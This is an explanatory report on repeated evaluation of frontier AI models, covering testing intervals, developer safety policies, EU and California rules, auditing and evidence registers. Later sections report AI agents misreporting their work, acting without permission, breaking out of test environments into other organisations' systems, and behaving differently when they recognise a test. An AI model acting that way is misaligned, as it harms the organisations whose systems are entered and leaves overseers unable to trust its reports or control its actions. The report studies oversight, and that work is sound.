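Frequent measurement doesn't make each measurement reliable. Suppose the company in the first example scans 1,000 outputs a week, so that up to five leaks count as a pass. An assistant that leaks in 0.6% of its outputs would pass in about 45% of weeks. Its chance of passing four weeks in a row is only about 4%, which is an advantage over an annual audit. But an assistant with a true rate of 0.4%, which is within the limit, would fail in about 11 weeks of the year. Waiting for several failures in a row reduces these false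 alarms but slows the response.

The result also depends on the scanner. If it detects only half the leaks, a measured rate of 0.3% means a true rate of 0.6%. ETSI requires companies to identify such sources of uncertainty, but its sample report gives a single figure without a margin of error. The figure also doesn't measure risk. At a million outputs a year, the limit permits 5,000 leaks, whether they contain first names or medical histories.

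Results are also hard to compare because each company chooses its own measures and limits, so one "conformant" assistant might leak data ten times as often as another. An outside assessor has to verify or accept those choices, but a company that assesses itself has no such check. Common standards with fixed limits would solve much of this, and ETSI expects the method to work better with them.

When announcing the specification, ETSI (2026) argued that one-time audits are no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining. According to the specification, the AI Act doesn't require continuous auditing, but future European standards probably will. The specification also assumes that companies can translate requirements into measurements for any type of AI system. That is plausible for leaks and shifts in data, but it is much harder to see what a weekly scan should measure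 to show that a model wouldn't help someone build a weapon, or that it behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

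## Iterative evaluation: when and why to test again

A company that follows ETSI's method and scans its assistant's outputs every week repeats one measurement against one limit, even if it chose the wrong thing to measure. In iterative evaluation, assessors go back over the whole assessment. They ask again what could go wrong, how one event would affect others and how likely the harm is, and they change any answer that no longer holds.

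### What makes a new round

Monitoring means collecting signals from a system while people use it, such as complaints or blocked requests, so that assessors can see when something has crossed a limit they set earlier. Srivastava (2026) points out in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, that this monitoring does not show whether the safeguards work. A filter that blocks 1,000 requests a day might be stopping criminals, or stopping chemistry students while the criminals get through.

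Rerunning the same test can miss changes in how people use a model. Suppose a developer tests in January whether its model can break into a simulated company network, then repeats the test in June and gets the same score. Meanwhile, hackers have written software that lets the model make hundreds of attempts and learn from its failures. The June score is accurate, but only for a way of using the model that serious attackers have abandoned. In a new round of evaluation, the developer would test the model with the hackers' software.

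Anthropic originally specified its tests in advance but stopped doing so in 2024. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that predefined tests may miss emerging risks, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Since then, it has based its arguments on the best evidence available at the time.

A model can need testing again even if it hasn't changed. Testers try to draw out a model's full ability with good instructions and tools, a process called elicitation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single elicitation as a lower bound, because people may later draw out more of the same model's ability.

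Engineers who assess aircraft or reactors have less reason to repeat their assessments. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the safety argument for a traditional system is largely settled once engineers have checked it against fixed requirements, and stays settled until the design changes. By contrast, a hospital that builds a tool on another company's AI model may not know when that company updates the model.

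### One finding, followed through a round

In early August 2026, OpenAI found that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The critical level is one of the capability thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework, which it had last revised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). After more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, defines the threshold as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In July, a different unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite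 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Suppose the hospital regulator from the earlier sections, whose figures are invented, starts a new round when it hears this. If it only updated its scores, it would record that one more model had crossed a threshold.

The regulator first revisits its scenarios. In the closed futures, it relied on suppliers to suspend attackers' accounts, but no account exists when a model breaks out of its developer's own test environment. The regulator therefore adds how well developers contain the models they are testing as a third driving force, alongside openness and automation. Giving it two states turns the four futures into eight. The open futures also look more urgent. In them, downloadable models trail the best closed ones by less than six months, so hospitals would have only that long after Astra's release before anyone could download an equally capable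 model.

The causal map needs a new arrow. In the old map, stronger models affected incidents only indirectly, by making competition fiercer. The Hugging Face breach suggests that capability can cause incidents directly, so the assessors draw an arrow from capability to incidents and give it a weight of +0.3. The equation for incidents becomes

incidents = −0.6 × testing time + 0.3 × capability.

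When we solve the five equations again, a one-unit push on competition raises incidents by 0.542 instead of 0.405, about a third more. Longer testing now solves only part of the problem, because some of the new incidents happen during the tests.

Then the assessors revise the estimates. In the ransomware model of the earlier section, criminals with unrestricted access to AI caused an expected loss of $78 million a year. The experts now raise the chance of completing the second step from 0.6 to 0.8, which brings the loss to

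60 × 6 × (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3) × $2 million ≈ $104 million.

If attackers have a one-in-four chance of getting access, the expected loss rises from $34 million to $41 million. That chance is close to zero while the model is unreleased, so the estimate rises very little for this month but a lot for the month after release. The breach during testing needs its own risk model because it involves no criminals. If a developer ran 10,000 such tests a year and each had a 1-in-50,000 chance of ending in a breach, it should expect one about every five years.

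Finally, because of the new pathway, the regulator should next measure whether developers' test environments can contain the models being tested. OpenAI has begun testing this itself. It reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its systems.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest thing developers have to a full round. Under its policy, each report must describe how the company decides which catastrophic risks to assess, how its models might cause them, the test results, the safeguards and the risk that remains. The company must also review its decisions to begin using models internally since the last report and judge whether they still seem reasonable given what it has learned. The policy does not require the reports to include alternative futures or a map of how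 the risks affect one another. It requires an analysis of competitors only if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models already pose a high risk.

### Four ways to time a round

| Timing | A round starts when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A set period has passed | AI may improve faster than the schedule allows for |
| Event trigger | Something named in advance happens, such as a release or a serious incident | Someone has to judge whether the event is big enough |
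| Alert threshold | A test score comes within a set distance of a capability threshold | The test may miss an ability |
| Expiry of evidence | A result reaches its end date, or something it depended on changes | Assessors must record what every result depends on |

A fixed testing schedule is easy to check and hard to evade, but frequent testing can lower the quality of each round. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy changes that one set of tests finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation. In 2024 the company extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

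Some developers have timed rounds of testing by their models' progress. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the algorithms. Anthropic's interval that year was a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after the initial training.

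The advantage of such a rule over a fixed calendar schedule is that it requires more frequent tests when AI progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a rule that requires tests after each sixfold increase would trigger them about every ten months, and a fourfold rule about every seven and a half. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and the two rules would require tests about every five months and every four.

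An event trigger prevents needless retesting of a model that hasn't changed, but developers can avoid a round of tests by calling each change minor. An alert threshold works only if the tests detect the ability, so it would not help with a model that performs worse when it recognises a test.

An expiry date on a test result gives the developer a reason to retest on time, because any permission that rests on the result ends when it expires. With only a testing schedule, people usually keep relying on the old result when a team misses a test. Certificates under the EU AI Act already expire, though they can last for years.

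### How long the interval can be

How often to test depends on how far a model is from a dangerous level, how quickly models are improving and how long safeguards take to install. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards once its models can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 32 hours. In its last test, they could complete 8-hour tasks. The safety margin, m, is the number of doublings between the tested level and the threshold, here two (from 8 to 16 to 32 hours).

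Better tools use up part of the margin even if the developer trains nothing new. Let e be the number of doublings that people add to a released model in this way. With e = 0.5, the 8-hour model becomes an 11-hour model. New models then have m − e doublings left to cover. If each doubling takes D months, they reach the threshold after

(m − e) × D months.

The developer needs L months to run the next round of tests and install the safeguards. To finish in time, it must start that round within

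(m − e) × D − L months

of the last test. With m = 2, e = 0.5 and L = 3, the results are as follows.

| Doubling time (D) | Models reach the threshold after | Next round must start within |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 2 months | 3 months | No time |

When AI improves three times as fast, with a doubling every two months instead of every six, the interval between rounds of testing shrinks to zero, not just to a third, because L, the time to test and install safeguards, stays the same. The developer would have to start each round on the day it finished the last one, and any delay would leave a model past the threshold without protection. Building the safeguards in advance helps more than hurrying the tests. If they are ready and only a month of testing remains, L falls to one month and the interval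 grows from zero to two months.

The same formula shows where to put an alert threshold. If a developer tests every T months, the alert has to be at least

e + (T + L) / D

doublings below the capability threshold. With three months between tests and a four-month doubling time, that is two doublings, so the alert for a 32-hour threshold belongs at 8 hours. With a two-month doubling time it is 3.5 doublings, and the alert belongs at just under 3 hours.

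The doubling time has to be measured, and the measurements disagree. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that this length had risen from under ten minutes to about half an hour in a year, which implies a doubling time of seven and a half months or less. By the end of 2026, the strongest models often finished eight-hour tasks. That is four doublings from half an hour, and if they took ten months, D is 2.5 months and the next round must start within about three weeks. This overstates the speed, because "often" is a looser standard than the "reliably" of the February report. Still, a developer that plans for a doubling time of seven and a half months, and so waits up to eight months between rounds, seems to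 be relying on an outdated pace. These measurements also cover only software tasks, and skill in biology or persuasion may grow at a different rate.

The formula assumes that D stays constant. If the developer plans for a D of four months but faster progress shortens it to three, the developer starts testing after three months and finishes after six, but its models reach the threshold after four and a half. Assessors could guard against this by using the fastest pace in their scenarios, which the record of AI forecasts supports.

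The formula also assumes that the last test found everything the model could do. If the testers used poor tools and missed half a doubling, the true margin is 1.5, and with a four-month doubling time the developer has one month instead of three. Anthropic's experience suggests that m is the least reliable number in the formula. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer between tested models and the threshold, but the company found that tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer. It removed the figure in 2024 because evaluation science was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

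Finally, the formula treats progress as smooth, but a developer's models improve in jumps, and a single new model could use up the remaining margin. The interval is therefore the longest a developer should wait between rounds of testing, and the developer still has to test each new model before anyone uses it.

### The schedules developers have set

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. It also calls for an analysis between reports when Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The same applies if Anthropic finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research than earlier models did, in which case it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

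With the example values above, testing every six months is enough only if capabilities take at least six months to double, and testing every three months is enough only if they take at least four. The extra analyses shorten the gap, but the 30 days begin when Anthropic decides that the internal model is riskier, so a slow decision delays the report. Each Risk Report describes the situation as of up to 30 days before publication, so just before the next one comes out, readers could be relying on information that is seven months old. Anthropic also tests outside the Risk Reports and publishes results with new models.

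Google has dropped the fixed interval between evaluations that it aimed for in 2024. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it assesses a new frontier model before the model's first external release. For later versions, it uses general benchmarks, and sometimes shorter versions of its danger tests, to check whether the model has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier judgement that its risks were acceptable. It also sets alert thresholds meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

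Google's policy comes closest to the formula because it allows for more frequent tests or different alert thresholds if the rate of progress makes the safety buffer too small, but it gives no number for the buffer or the rate. When a model reaches an alert, Google may also decide that the critical level is still distant and move the alert. That makes sense if the test was easier than the real task, but otherwise it reduces the margin. In the example, moving the alert from 8 hours to 16 would leave one doubling. At a four-month doubling time, that is two months after allowing for better tools, and the safeguards need three.

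OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company meets the law, and its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributes the urgency of its work on safeguards to the Hugging Face breach, the findings on Astra and rapid progress in its own research.

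Since then OpenAI has tied assessment to stages of development. A model must pass one safety review before employees can use it outside research and another before its public release. The earlier review catches dangers that a check just before release would miss. The Hugging Face breach, for example, involved a model that no customer had used. The company also records foreseeable changes that would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk, so it knows what to watch for.

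All these companies can change their own schedules. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. Some of these revisions are useful, since a threshold that proves impossible to apply needs rewriting. Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated research more than once for that reason. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has improved its schedule or relaxed it.

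### The EU code of practice and California's SB 53

Developers of general-purpose models can sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models, which it describes as posing systemic risk. Signatories write a report on each of these models justifying why its risks are acceptable, and must update the report when they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Further training, a new use that raises the risk or a serious incident could each undermine it.

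For a developer's most capable models, the chapter also sets a six-month interval for updates. OpenAI's framework describes this as deciding every six months whether to update, with three exceptions: the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, the company will release a more capable model within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at trigger points such as the release of an updated version.

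The exception for unchanged capabilities makes the lighter tests more important, because a developer can't know that a model's capabilities are the same without testing it. People outside the company are the most likely to have extended those capabilities. If the lighter tests use last year's tools, the developer will find no change and skip the update.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must release a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their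 assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Under this approach, the state does not decide how often to test for a given danger. The three-month summaries could still help a regulator decide this, because a series of them would show how quickly internal models are approaching a threshold. The regulator could then estimate D without relying on public releases.

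| Source of the rule | Regular schedule | What brings a round forward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model, or a significantly riskier internal one |
| Google | No fixed interval | First external release, a material gain in ability, or an alert |
| OpenAI | Decision on updating model reports every 6 months, and a yearly review of the framework | A material change in ability or use, or a serious incident |
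| EU code of practice | Updated report every 6 months on the most capable models, with exceptions | Reason to believe the case for accepting the risk no longer holds |
| SB 53 | Yearly review of the framework, and summaries on internal use every 3 months by default | A new or substantially modified model |

### Certificates that lapse when something changes

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors check different things at different frequencies. A company's governance, safety culture and security change slowly, so a thorough audit once or twice a year is enough. Training runs, releases and incidents would trigger a review of whether the company followed its own controls. They recommend automated monitoring for model behaviour and settings, which can change from day to day.

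Brundage and colleagues also propose live certification. Each certificate would name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the configuration of its safeguards and how the company makes the model available. If one of these changes materially, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until an auditor has reviewed it. ETSI's "living certificate" lapses when a measurement fails, whereas this one could lapse while every measurement is still fine, because the measurements no longer describe the system in use.

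It is hard to decide which changes are material. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for AI, for example for how large a gain in ability should require a new certificate. If the threshold is too low, a developer that updates its model every week never has a valid certificate, and if it is too high, a certificate can remain valid after the system has changed substantially. It also matters who sets the threshold, because an auditor who depends on one company for income has a reason to find that its changes are minor. Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that avoid this conflict of interest.

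### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Lee and colleagues, most of them at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, apply the same idea to safety cases. In their design, a developer uses software to build the case and link each claim to its evidence. Each new test or design change updates the case. A government body or accredited third party then checks that the evidence is authentic and the argument is complete. A registry keeps the approved versions so that overseers can compare them over time.

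Suppose a hospital's safety case claims that its AI assistant reveals patient data in fewer than 0.5% of outputs. Software can update the evidence for that claim every night. If the rate rises to 0.7%, the claim fails and everyone can see which conclusions depended on it. This is much better than relying on a document that staff haven't consulted since they bought the system.

The software is less useful when the numbers are right but the argument is wrong. The hospital may have reasoned that low leak rates make the assistant safe because doctors read every summary before anyone acts on it. If the doctors stop reading the summaries, neither the leak rate nor the safety case changes. To notice the problem, someone has to go through the reasoning again or find a way to measure whether the doctors are reading. A safety case that updates itself can therefore be part of a round but can't replace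 one.

### Evidence with an expiry date

Srivastava's R-BED has the most detailed rules for deciding which evidence a change affects. An organisation keeps a register in which each entry records a claim, the test behind it, the exact configuration tested, a review date and the components the result depends on, including the model, its instructions, its tools and its safeguards. When a component changes, the effect on the evidence depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relied on that component.

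| Evidence's dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for new decisions until someone has rerun the test. Once evidence is invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved, and R-BED does not allow full deployment while a claim about a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. A permission to operate can't last longer than the evidence that supports it. The suggested limits range from 90 days for systems that need the closest monitoring to 365 days for the rest.

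Srivastava uses the invented example of a customer service agent that can issue refunds. Testers try 25 times to push through a refund above the agent's limit, and a control on the company's server stops every attempt. But 25 clean attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 13.7%, so the claim that the rate is within the company's 10% maximum remains unresolved. After 60 clean attempts, the upper bound is 6.0% and the claim passes. If the company later makes a major change to the model, that evidence becomes invalid and the claim is unresolved again. A separate test of how quickly staff detect problems remains valid because it didn't depend on the model.

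Such rules make it clear how much work retesting takes. If a control fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 299 this is just under 5%, so 299 attempts without a failure are needed to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. Ruling out a 0.1% rate takes 2,995. A company that needs to rule out a 0.1% rate and changes its model every month would have to run nearly 36,000 attempts a year to support one claim, unless it can show that the control works the same way regardless of the model.

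Srivastava acknowledges that, under the register, many small patches could add up to a large change without any of them requiring a retest, as they did for the CV-sorting tool in the previous section. He recommends that organisations set a limit on accumulated changes but does not model one. He also describes the cadences and the table as illustrative defaults.

Nobody has tested whether R-BED improves decisions. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to check, including whether reviewers would agree on the status of the same evidence and whether teams could keep the records at an acceptable cost. The method also looks better suited to some systems than others. The refund agent's most important safeguard runs on a server outside the model, so a minor model update doesn't invalidate all the company's evidence. But when a developer tests whether a new general-purpose model could help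 someone build a weapon, nearly all the evidence depends critically on the model itself, so each major version would invalidate almost all of it.

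## How repeated evaluation has worked so far

Testing models repeatedly is worthwhile only if the tests find dangers early enough and the people in charge act on the results. There is little public evidence on either point, and most of it comes from the developers.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In late September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model in the same line as the one whose hacking ability had prompted new tests in August. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people want. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model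 over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, the model was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

Having the predecessor's results to compare with must have helped OpenAI, because it is easier to notice that deception has increased than to decide from a single result how much is too much. The decision came a day before the company's annual developer conference, where it has often launched products, so it was probably a real sacrifice for the company.

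The case is weaker evidence about the tests themselves, because they caught deception that testers could see, and a model that deceived people more skilfully might have scored better. The public account also comes from OpenAI, which had to choose where to set the bar. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and making it so cautious that it gives up at obstacles. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports her saying that the bar is particularly high for models released to users. This leaves open how high the bar is for models that only staff use.

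### Breaches that came to light later

Models in internal use caused many of the problems in 2026. The Hugging Face breach began when OpenAI gave hundreds of internal agents a cybersecurity test. The Australian government and the United Nations later discovered that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive techniques to get into their websites. By mid-October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

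Many of OpenAI's other publicly known cases also involved models it never meant to release, so a final check before release could not have prevented them. In the Hugging Face case the test itself led to the harm, so anyone planning repeated evaluation has to treat each round as a possible source of danger, especially when the model is told to hack something.

OpenAI was also slow to find some of these cases, or at least to tell the victims. Information Age reported that one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government heard about it in September. In a later case, an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent a question to a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and the company paused training on its most capable models. It also began requiring engineers to use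 stronger guardrails when testing.

The breaches changed decisions, though too late for the organisations whose systems the agents had entered. The 15-minute detection is encouraging, but it is one case, and nobody outside the company can tell how many the monitoring missed. OpenAI is reviewing what its newer models did during past tests and has said it may find more incidents. A growing list of old cases could therefore mean that the company is searching harder, rather than that its models are behaving worse.

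### Ratings of what developers promise

Outsiders see little of this testing, so they often judge developers by their published policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated 12 companies' policies for SaferAI, which also built the cyberattack models described earlier. They scored each policy from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, another scored their governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

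Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would have scored 54%.

One criterion covers how often a company retests its models. For full marks, a policy has to set a schedule based on both time and the growth of computing power used in training, and give reasons for it. Anthropic, the only company to set both kinds of interval, scored 100%. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising tests every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance. Microsoft, which promised to test at least every six months, scored 75%. G42 and Magic scored 50%, Google DeepMind 10%, and the other six, including OpenAI and Meta, 0%.

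These scores measure promises, not testing. OpenAI got nothing for frequency but tested GPT-6.1 Astra closely enough to cancel it. xAI had promised to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on them. The total score also says little about retesting, because frequency makes up only

0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 1.25%

of it. Full marks for frequency would have raised OpenAI's total by about one point.

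Two other results suggest that many companies would keep testing for the same risks and could miss new ones, however often they tested. Nine of the 12 scored 0% for trying to find unknown kinds of risk before release, and the other three scored 10% or less. Ten scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside their models, such as attackers becoming more capable.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that SaferAI helped G42 write its policy, which came third. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do beyond their policies, gave Google DeepMind 20%, the same as SaferAI, but gave Meta 5%, compared with SaferAI's 21%. The ratings are also out of date. Anthropic earned its 100% for a May 2025 version of its policy, which it has since replaced with one built around regular Risk Reports.

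### When another round adds little

A test stops being informative once models can do nearly all of it, which researchers call saturation. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath is already close to that point. Suppose four successive models solve 30, 39, 40 and 40 of the 40 tasks in a hacking test. Evaluators can't tell from the last two scores whether a model barely manages the hardest task or is far beyond it. A risk model that uses the score as an indicator would show no increase in risk between those two rounds, even if the second model was far more capable.

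Testers can write harder tasks, but they can't compare the results with earlier rounds unless they give both tests to the same model. If the model that solved 39 of the old tasks solves 12 of 50 new ones, and the next model solves 25 of the new ones, the next model has improved on the first.

Better scores on safety tests can be misleading too. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that these scores often rise because models have become more capable in general, not because developers have made them safer. A company could therefore report better scores in every round without improving its safety work.

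Prandi and colleagues examined whether common tests cover the risks that regulators care about. They took the benchmarks that five leading developers reported using, chose five that seemed relevant to the European Union's code of practice, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions, including 115,700 from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 58,492 from a test of social bias. The researchers prepared 597 questions labelled by people to check a language model against, then used the model to sort the benchmark questions by the 13 capabilities and nine tendencies in the code.

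On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. The other 20 categories accounted for about 7%. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research by itself.

Developers may still test for these abilities. The researchers left out benchmarks of programming and mathematics, which are probably closer to AI research than anything in their sample, and their six benchmarks did not include specialised tests such as Cybench. But the study shows that a regulator who received monthly scores on these benchmarks would learn nothing about loss of control.

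Repeating evaluations also helps little if models behave differently when they recognise a test. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, so testers have lost one way of noticing the problem.

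Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors must also sample how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. Assessors could run advance tests to look for new dangers and sample real use to check whether the test results carry over.

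### Standards that loosen between rounds

Iterative evaluation allows assessors to revise their standards along with their findings, so a developer could lower a standard that its next model would fail. xAI's draft safety policy contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final policy, published in August, had no such thresholds. The thresholds were only in a draft, and Stelling and colleagues do not claim to know why xAI removed them. But xAI also committed to outside tests of its safeguards in February, then later said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications.

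Google DeepMind made similar changes between the second and third versions of its policy. In the second version, the company promised to update its safety arguments after new tests, but in the third it said that it might do so if necessary. The third version also allowed the company to defend a release by comparing the model's risk with that of competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes.

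Anthropic did publish its reasons when it made a bigger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky, who explained the change publicly, for the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. A company that must stop training when a model crosses a line has a strong incentive to conclude that it has not.

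Competition is another argument for flexibility. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has said that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals keep weaker safeguards. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, if a rival had reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because doing so would add little to the existing risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

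Critics worry that if every developer reasons this way, one company lowering its safeguards will let the others lower theirs without adding much risk by comparison, and standards will fall across the industry. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the dropped commitment. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they may not all object to the same thing.

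An outside body could decide whether a model has crossed the line, which would address Anthropic's worry about distorted judgement without giving up the commitment. The competition argument is harder to answer, because no single company can make its rivals stop. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a developer can hold a model back at its own discretion. But cancelling one release is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing training while others continue, so the decision is weak evidence that a company would pause without a commitment.

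California's SB 53 may make vague safety policies more attractive. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy, so a precise promise is riskier than a loose one. But the law also requires developers to publish changes to their policies, which at least makes any loosening visible. Assessors could also judge each new model against both the old and new standards, so that readers would know whether it passed only because the company had changed the rule.

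### Cost, false reassurance and sudden jumps

The simplest objection to repeated evaluation is that it is expensive. Suppose a full round of tests costs $2 million. There is a 5% chance that the model has developed a serious new fault since the last round, which would cause $100 million in damage, and the tests would find 60% of such faults. The round is then worth

0.05 × 0.6 × $100 million = $3 million,

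which is more than it costs. If the model and its uses have hardly changed and the chance of a new fault is only 1%, the round is worth $600,000, and a lighter check makes more sense. The cost argument therefore supports running full rounds when something has changed, not giving them up.

But this sum counts all the damage, whoever suffers it. If the developer bears only a quarter of the $100 million, the first round is worth $750,000 to it, and it would be rational to skip the round. Hugging Face and the Australian government had no say in how carefully OpenAI tested its agents. The gap between the cost to a company and the cost to everyone else is a strong reason for regulators to set minimum schedules.

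Another objection is that a series of clean results makes people more confident than they should be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a test finds the ability 80% of the time when it is there. After one clean result, the chance that the model has the ability falls to

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

A second clean result lowers the chance to about 0.4%, but only if the second test could catch what the first one missed. If the company repeats the same test with the same blind spot, the chance stays at 2.2% however many rounds it runs. A one-time certificate has the same blind spot, with no later round in which to correct it. Companies can reduce the problem by changing the tasks, tools and testers between rounds, and by publishing which dangers they did not test for.

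Sudden jumps in ability between rounds are harder to deal with. Testing each new model partly solves the problem, and OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra's faults this way. But the summer's breaches suggest that an ability can also appear during training or in the first internal tests, so developers need to test partly trained versions and keep them contained.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the development of frontier models so that safety measures could keep up, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed the idea. Slower progress would give assessors more time between models, although each new model could still be much more capable than the last. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies to verify any slowdown, which would add to the workload of a profession that is still small.

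### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs the same range of expertise as the team that built the model, because otherwise it can't check some of the work. Finding enough qualified people is difficult. He told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that they mainly need access to staff.

Auditors with close access to a company, who have a desk there and go to its staff drinks, may find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators at Anthropic could publish their findings. The company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects that companies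 would still decide what to remove for political and commercial reasons. None of the 12 policies that Stelling and colleagues rated contained a commitment to let outside evaluators report without interference.

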